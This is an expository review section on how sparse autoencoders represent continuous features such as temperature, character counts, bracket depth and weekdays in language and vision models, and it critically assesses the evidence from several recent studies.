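These tests favour block models because the experimenters generated the data by adding points from a few small subspaces, which is the structure block models assume. The high scores show that the models can recover such sums when they exist, but not that real activations have this structure. Planting only one-direction features would show how often a block model fits a plane or a solid where there are only lines.

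One piece of evidence that Fel and colleagues offer from vision models is description length, the number of bits needed to transmit an activation to a chosen accuracy. They add up the bits for the identities of the active blocks, their coordinates, the remaining error, and each activation's share of the dictionary. Identifying blocks takes fewer bits than identifying individual directions. Picking 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes about 164 bits, while picking 48 directions out of 24,576 takes about 497.

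Fel and colleagues trained 96 versions of each design on activations from the last layer of DINOv3, a vision model, and compared them at the accuracy needed for image classification. For the Grassmannian design, blocks of two to four dimensions gave the shortest descriptions at every dictionary size and sparsity tested. For the Vanilla design, the best blocks had one, two or three dimensions, and with one-dimensional blocks this design is an ordinary SAE. They caution that the minima are shallow and that only the general direction is reliable. Each comparison fixes the number of active units, which gives a block model more active coordinates than the SAE. The bit count includes those coordinates, but an SAE with more active latents might still have done better. A fairer comparison would use the shortest description each design achieves at any setting.

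The other evidence comes from the curve detectors of InceptionV1, which motivated the first work on planted circles. SAE latents divide up the orientations much as the neurons do, but Fel and colleagues found one 16-dimensional Grassmannian block that stayed active at every orientation. As they rotated a synthetic curve through 360°, the block's contribution traced a closed loop. About 59% of the contribution's variance followed the sine and cosine of the angle, 18% those of twice the angle, and 12% those of three times the angle.

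This is a rippled circle with weaker waves at higher frequencies. To check that the featurizer hadn't created the ripples, Fel and colleagues kept only the basic circle in the input, replaced everything else with noise of equal strength, and passed the result through the same block. The second and third waves then carried only 0.04% of the variance each, so the ripples came from the network. This is good evidence that one block can hold a natural loop that SAEs divide up. But a block this wide could also hold unrelated features, and a test on curves alone can't rule that out.

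A shape can have a stable rank near three and still need a much wider block. Stable rank is a block's total variance divided by the variance along its strongest axis. The InceptionV1 loop would have a stable rank of about 3.4 if each wave divides its variance evenly between sine and cosine, but its first three waves alone span six dimensions. Fel and colleagues found that stable rank in DINOv3 levelled off at about three, even in blocks with room for 16 dimensions, and concluded that the average concept is roughly three-dimensional. Those concepts could also span more dimensions than their stable rank suggests.

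Neither piece of evidence comes from text. Fel and colleagues suspect that block sparsity applied directly to language or video would mismatch the data, much as an ordinary SAE mismatches a sum of manifolds.

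## Reading latents and counting features in language models

Researchers have no list of planted features to check an SAE against when it is trained on a language model, but they can still control one variable in the text. Bhalla and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B the sentence "Today it's {f} degrees Fahrenheit outside" with 150 different temperatures and recorded the activation at the last word. This kind of test falls between planted shapes and ordinary text, because it uses real activations from artificial text.

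### Prompts with a known variable

To run the test, the researcher:

1. writes sentences with a slot for the variable and fills the slot with every value;
2. records the model's activation at a fixed place in each sentence;
3. runs the activations through an SAE trained on ordinary text;
4. plots each latent's tuning curve;
5. averages the activations for each value and plots the averages along their principal components.

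| | Planted data | Known-variable prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Value on each sample | known | known |
| Whether the activations contain this variable | certain | inferred |
| The variable's contribution to each activation | recorded | estimated from averages |
| Other active features | recorded | unknown |
| Total number of features | known | unknown |

The averages are a good estimate of the variable's contribution only if everything else about the sentences is the same for every value, which is hard to arrange. The temperature sentence always ends in "outside", but the sentence for years, "The date is {year}", ends in the year. Llama 3.1 splits 1987 into two tokens, "198" and "7", so the last token changes with the year, and a latent that only detects the token "7" will seem to respond to certain years.

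Using one template is also risky. Bhalla and colleagues had one sentence per value, with 150 for temperature, 99 for age and 199 for year, so their tuning curves can't show whether a latent would respond the same way to a value in a different sentence.

Two variables can also change together, which makes it hard to tell which one a latent tracks. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) looked for latents that track the number of characters so far in a line. It wrapped every line at 150 characters, so a latent that peaks 140 characters into the line could instead be tracking the number of characters left, which is 10. Varying the line width would show which count the latent tracks.

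Inserting an artificial shape into real activations would avoid most of these problems. The experimenter would take a random tenth of a model's recorded activations, add to each a point at a random angle on a small circle, and train an SAE on the full set. The experimenter would know the circle's exact contribution, and the interference would come from the model's own features. No published test appears to have done this with a circle or any other curved shape.

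*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closest by planting the variable in the training text. While Gemma 2 2B wrote ordinary documents, Jerpelea pushed its activations along one of eight unrelated SAE directions. The direction stayed the same for about 20 tokens on average, then switched to one of its two neighbours on an imaginary ring. Jerpelea then trained a small language model on about 100 million tokens of this text and averaged its activations for each of the eight states. The averages used only the text before the first switch, so that traces of an earlier state couldn't create a ring.

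The averages fitted a circle better in the planted order than in any of the other 2,519 possible orders. In a control model, whose training text jumped between states at random, the planted order did not stand out. But the ring was faint. It explained 38% of the variance among the averages, while eight averages with no structure would give about 29%, because a circle uses two of their seven dimensions. Jerpelea didn't test whether an SAE trained on the small model would recover the ring.

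### Temperatures, years and colours in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested nine variables at layer 19 of Llama 3.1 8B: colour, temperature, age, geographical position, weekday, year, formality, sentence length and political bias. They trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens, using five designs: L1, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka, which nests small dictionaries inside larger ones. Of the 25 SAEs listed, 16 passed the cut-off of 85% of variance explained.

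Restricted R² kept rising as latents were added, and levelled off only when their number was well past each shape's embedding dimension. Some excess is expected, because even a compact solution for a centred shape needs two latents per dimension, but the paper describes the plateau as late enough to count as dilution. The published curve is an average over all the variables and SAE designs, so it shows that compact capture isn't typical but leaves open whether an SAE compactly captured one of the simpler variables, such as temperature, whose averages lie roughly along a line.

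On the years, the ten strongest latents in each SAE mostly had tuning curves with smooth, overlapping humps. Most of the SAEs had latents for the final digit as well as for the decade.

Unlike a tile, each digit latent covers about twenty separate points along the curve. A latent that fires for the final 7 and another that fires for the 1980s can together identify 1987, so no single latent needs to represent that year. Ten digit latents and twenty decade latents could identify 200 years this way. The way years are split into tokens would be a simple explanation for the digit latents, but the curve could also have a ten-year ripple. Reading the activation a few words after the year, or spelling the year out in words, would help decide between these explanations.

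### Character counts in Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) avoided several of these problems while studying how Claude 3.5 Haiku decides when to start a new line. They removed the line breaks from varied prose and rewrapped it at 28 line widths from 15 to 150 characters. To break lines correctly, the model has to track how many characters the current line contains.

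Their dictionary was a crosscoder, a relative of the SAE that covers several layers at once, with 10 million latents. They plotted every latent's average activation against the character count and found ten whose activation varied strongly with the count, each forming a smooth hump. At most counts, two of the ten were active. The humps were wider at higher counts, so the dictionary divided high counts more coarsely than low ones.

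The researchers also averaged the layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150. The averages lay along a twisting curve, and six dimensions accounted for 95% of their variance. A reconstruction from the ten latents alone followed the curve closely, with slight kinks near the latents' directions. When they replaced the six-dimensional part of an activation with the average for a different count, the model's prediction of where to break the line changed. This shows that the model uses the subspace, which can't be established from a tuning curve alone.

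A simpler test, linear regression, would have missed the curve. It predicted the character count with an R² of 0.985, but that doesn't show that the model stores the count along one direction. Even when a curve winds through six dimensions, a regression can often find a direction along which the readings rise steadily, and the R² doesn't reflect the rest of the curve's shape.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that the ten latents and the curve are two descriptions of the same thing. The latents' activations locate a point on the curve, and the curve explains why neighbouring latents fire together. The researchers say the latent description is true but needlessly complicated, and they call the extra complication a "complexity tax".

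One attention head (a component that moves information between tokens) compares the current count with the line width by rotating one curve until it lines up with the other at a small offset. If ten latents cover the count and ten more cover the width, describing the same operation in terms of latents takes up to 100 pairwise interactions instead of one rotation.

T-Tech found similar humps in public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. The peaks of the top 20 latents were spread over nearly the whole line, and the subspace these latents spanned contained almost all of the curve. The humps were less clean in GPT-2, whose four sizes predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks correctly. The line width was fixed, but these results are still good evidence that the pattern isn't specific to Claude or to crosscoders.

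### Bracket depth and the size of numbers

In *Geometry of Ordinal Representations in Language Models*, Bassi and Tomar (2026) looked for the same pattern in other ordered variables, using Gemma Scope SAEs with 16,000 latents on two Gemma 2 models. For each variable they took the 20 latents whose average activation varied most between values. They called a latent selective if its peak was more than three times its mean, and monotonic if its tuning curve only rose or only fell.

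| Variable | Number of values | Selective, 2B | Monotonic, 2B | Selective, 9B | Monotonic, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket depth | 11 | 15 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| Indentation of code | 6 | 7 | 4 | 8 | 4 |
| Table row | 15 | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1 |
| Size of a number (power of ten) | 9 | 12 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

Bassi and Tomar conclude that latents tile bracket depth in an orderly way but don't form an orderly family for the size of numbers. The scores support this less firmly than they seem to. In a clean tiling of a line, only the latents at the two ends are monotonic, because all the others rise and then fall. Finding no monotonic latents is therefore only weak evidence against tiling. Bassi and Tomar's description of the tuning curves for numbers as erratic is stronger evidence. Counting the peaks in each curve would measure directly how erratic it is.

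The selectivity scores aren't comparable between variables either. A latent that fires equally on just two of the 11 bracket depths has a peak 5.5 times its mean and counts as selective, but one that fires equally on just two of the six indentation levels has a peak exactly 3 times its mean and doesn't.

The bracket result also has problems. At layer 8 of the smaller model, the average activations for depths 2 to 10 had almost the same direction, and depth 0 was separate from them. A line from depth 0 to the rest would then explain most of the variance even if the other depths were in no particular order. A classifier that read the depth from activations was right on 99% of its training examples but only about 54% of new ones. The evidence looks more like a strong signal for "no open brackets" than a finely divided scale of depth.

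The numbers came from ordinary web text, where a number's size is correlated with the subject. Most years have four digits, for example, so a latent for dates would peak in the thousands even if it didn't represent size. The experiment does show that an SAE need not form a tidy family of latents for every ordered variable. A fairer comparison would put numbers of every size into the same sentences, as Bhalla and colleagues did with temperatures.

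### Weekdays as seven separate states

All these tests assume that values between the measured points are meaningful. For weekdays, the main evidence for this was that the phrases "very early" and "very late" moved a day's position towards its neighbours in Mistral 7B. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) examined this more closely, mainly in Llama 3.1 8B, and found that the weekdays behave like seven separate states that happen to lie in a circle.

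They first moved an early-layer activation around the circle in equal steps and measured how much the later layers changed. The later layers changed much less near each day than between days. They then measured sensitivity to small changes across the whole plane and found seven spokes of low sensitivity running outwards from the centre, one through each day. Earlier work had linked low sensitivity to the regions where a model's activations normally fall.

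This test used layer 2, where an activation is still close to the representation of the token itself, and there are only seven day names. Some discreteness there is unsurprising. The other tests are less open to this objection:

- **Time of day.** In sentences such as "It was {time} on {day}", the hour moved a day's position by at most 6.3° around the circle, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. About 99.8% of the variation between hours lay outside the weekday plane.
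- **Effect on the output.** Moving an activation around the circle hardly changed the hour that the model predicted. Moving it in the direction that separates late from early, outside the plane, changed the prediction by one to two hours.
- **Uncertainty.** Sentences that left the day in doubt mostly moved activations along the spokes rather than into the gaps between them.
- **Ordinary text.** In tens of thousands of web excerpts ending in a weekday, the activations formed seven clusters with little between them. Changing the context shifted all seven together without rotating the circle.

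These results substantially weaken the case for a continuous weekday variable, though the circle still reflects the calendar order of the days. The earlier interventions that replaced one day with another began and ended on real days, so they don't show whether the variable is continuous.

A set of spokes suits an SAE well because each spoke is a single direction along which a feature can be weaker or stronger, which is what one latent represents. Under Engels and colleagues' definition, exact spokes would be reducible, because each day's points lie along a line and never occur together with the other days' points.

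### Is tiling a fault?

Bhalla and colleagues regard tiling as a mismatch between the SAE and the model. They think it explains the instability between training runs, and also why steering with one latent often works badly and why automatic labels can be misleading. The shape is still present in the latents' joint activity, but nobody can see it by inspecting them one at a time. They propose making shapes, rather than directions, the basic units of interpretation.

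In the line-breaking study, Gurnee and colleagues compared dictionaries of different sizes and found that the latents for character count had very similar humps in each. They conclude that the division is "in some sense canonical" and that the runaway tiling that the allocation model predicts doesn't occur here. The character count starts at zero on each line, and they suspect that this fixed point anchors the humps. A continuous circle has no such point, so its tiles could differ more between runs.

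Noise may also limit how finely a dictionary tiles the curve. After the first layer, a classifier's estimate of the character count was typically off by 5 characters. Very narrow tiles would mostly split up this noise, which could explain why a dictionary of 10 million latents used only about ten on the curve.

I think each view is right about different variables, depending on whether values between the tiles' centres occur in real text and change what the model does. For character counts they do, since a line can have any whole number of characters and the model's behaviour depends on that number. The latents describe the count accurately, but the boundaries between them come from the dictionary. For weekdays, values between the centres seem not to occur, so one latent per day would match the model better than a continuous ring.

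Temperature hasn't been tested as strictly. When Bhalla and colleagues moved activations from cold to hot, the model's choice of words changed smoothly. This is weak evidence of continuity, because near the end of a network, moving between two separate states also changes the output probabilities smoothly. Gupta and colleagues, for example, found that the steps between weekdays were much less sharp when they intervened at layer 28.

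### Counting variables and labelling latents

The number of latents that respond to a variable depends on the dictionary and on the threshold for counting a response. It helps to also report the dimension of the subspace the latents span and the number of variables they encode. For character counts in Haiku, these are about ten latents, six dimensions and one variable. The latents were chosen for their smooth, strongly varying response curves, and a looser rule would have included more.

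Dividing the number of latents by a typical group size doesn't give the number of variables, because groups differ in size and a latent can serve several variables. Bassi and Tomar found four latents that ranked among the top 20 for more than one task. All four fired mainly at the value zero, so they seem to mark the start of any kind of structure. A label such as "bracket depth 0" would have been too narrow.

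Labels can also be accurate and still hide the variable. Goodfire gives the example of two latents at opposite ends of Llama's temperature range, labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and "Extreme heat and its effects on activities and environments". Someone who read only these labels might list two weather concepts and conclude that the model has no representation of mild temperatures. A better label would name the variable, the range and the sentences tested, for example "outdoor temperature, below about 40°F, in one sentence template". (The threshold here is invented.)

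Automatic labelling makes this problem worse because it usually relies on the passages where a latent fires most strongly. These passages show the peak of the tuning curve but little of its sides, and a property such as position in a line isn't visible in them. T-Tech found that the automatic labels of position latents were often plausible but missed what the latents tracked. People have the same difficulty. Gurnee and colleagues report seeing dozens of latents vaguely related to line breaks, which they couldn't tell apart until they tested them on text with controlled line widths.

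### Steering, and comparing dictionaries of different sizes

Researchers often test a latent by adding its decoder direction to an activation and watching how the output changes. On a curved shape, this can give the wrong value. Suppose the seven days lie evenly on a unit circle and each has a latent pointing at it. Adding one unit of the Thursday latent to a Monday activation gives a point halfway between Tuesday and Wednesday, at 45% of the normal strength. Adding three units gets within 12° of Thursday, but at more than twice the normal strength. Removing Monday's contribution before adding one unit of Thursday's gives the correct point for Thursday.

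So a failed attempt to steer with one latent doesn't show that the model ignores the variable. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), a language model estimates the average of a series of numbers. Moving its activations in a straight line from one average to another produced predictions that matched neither, while moving them along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the target. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) reports that distances along such curves match differences in the model's output. But the weekday results show that a curve fitted through a few points can also pass through regions the model never uses.

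Comparing dictionaries latent by latent has a similar weakness. The SAEs that Bhalla and colleagues trained on Llama had similar arrangements of a variable's values but different individual latents. Some of that similarity is unavoidable, because any SAE that reconstructs the activations well has to keep different values apart. The result still shows that the arrangement is safer to compare than the individual latents.

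If an SAE with twice as many latents has 14 for weekdays instead of 7, the extra ones may divide the week more finely, duplicate other latents or respond to something new. Varying a second property of the text helps to distinguish these cases. In the line-breaking study, three latents fired at character counts between about 20 and 45. One fired at every line width, another fired more on wide lines, and the third fired more near the end of the line. The extra latents were responding to a real difference in the text, which a plot against character count alone would not have shown.

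Some disagreement between dictionaries doesn't come from tiling. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the latents that changed between training runs each had little effect on reconstruction or on the model's predictions, and mostly fired on rare details of spelling and form. Overlapping tiles would also each have little effect, but rare details of spelling don't look like pieces of a single variable.

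### Reporting a family of weekday latents

Neuronpedia, a website that publishes SAE latents with automatic labels, has at least three weekday latents from one SAE on layer 7 of GPT-2 Small. Engels and colleagues found a circle of days in the same layer. Two language models labelled each latent.

| Latent | Label from GPT-3.5 Turbo | Label from GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 8179 | days of the week | repeated mentions of the word "Monday" |
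| 8048 | specific days of the week | specific days, particularly weekends and Sundays |
| 6531 | days of the week | specific days of the week |

The first set of labels suggests three copies of one feature. The second suggests a latent for Monday, one for the weekend and one for any day. Neither set is enough to decide, so the next step is to measure tuning curves with several templates that have a few words after the day name, such as "On {day} we went to the market". The results for a family of five latents might look like this (the numbers are invented, and each latent's highest average is 1).

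| Latent | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| B | 0 | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| E | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Latents A to D cover overlapping parts of the week. E fires about equally on every day, so its activation indicates that the text names a day but gives almost no information about which one. B peaks on Wednesday, but calling it "Wednesday" would hide its strong response to Tuesday and Thursday.

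The researcher would then decode A to D together, check how much of the variation between days they explain, and repeat this with random groups of four latents. Replacing one day's position in their subspace with another's would show whether the model uses it. If both checks succeeded, a fair report could read:

> Five latents in this SAE respond to weekday names in our six English templates. Four cover overlapping parts of the week and together explain 85% of the variance between days, compared with at most 4% for random groups of four. The fifth responds to any day. Changing the day within the four latents' subspace changed the model's answer to "What day is it?" in 70% of trials. We count the four latents as one variable with seven values, and the fifth as a signal that a day is present. We did not test whether positions between days mean anything, and a different SAE may divide the week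 differently.
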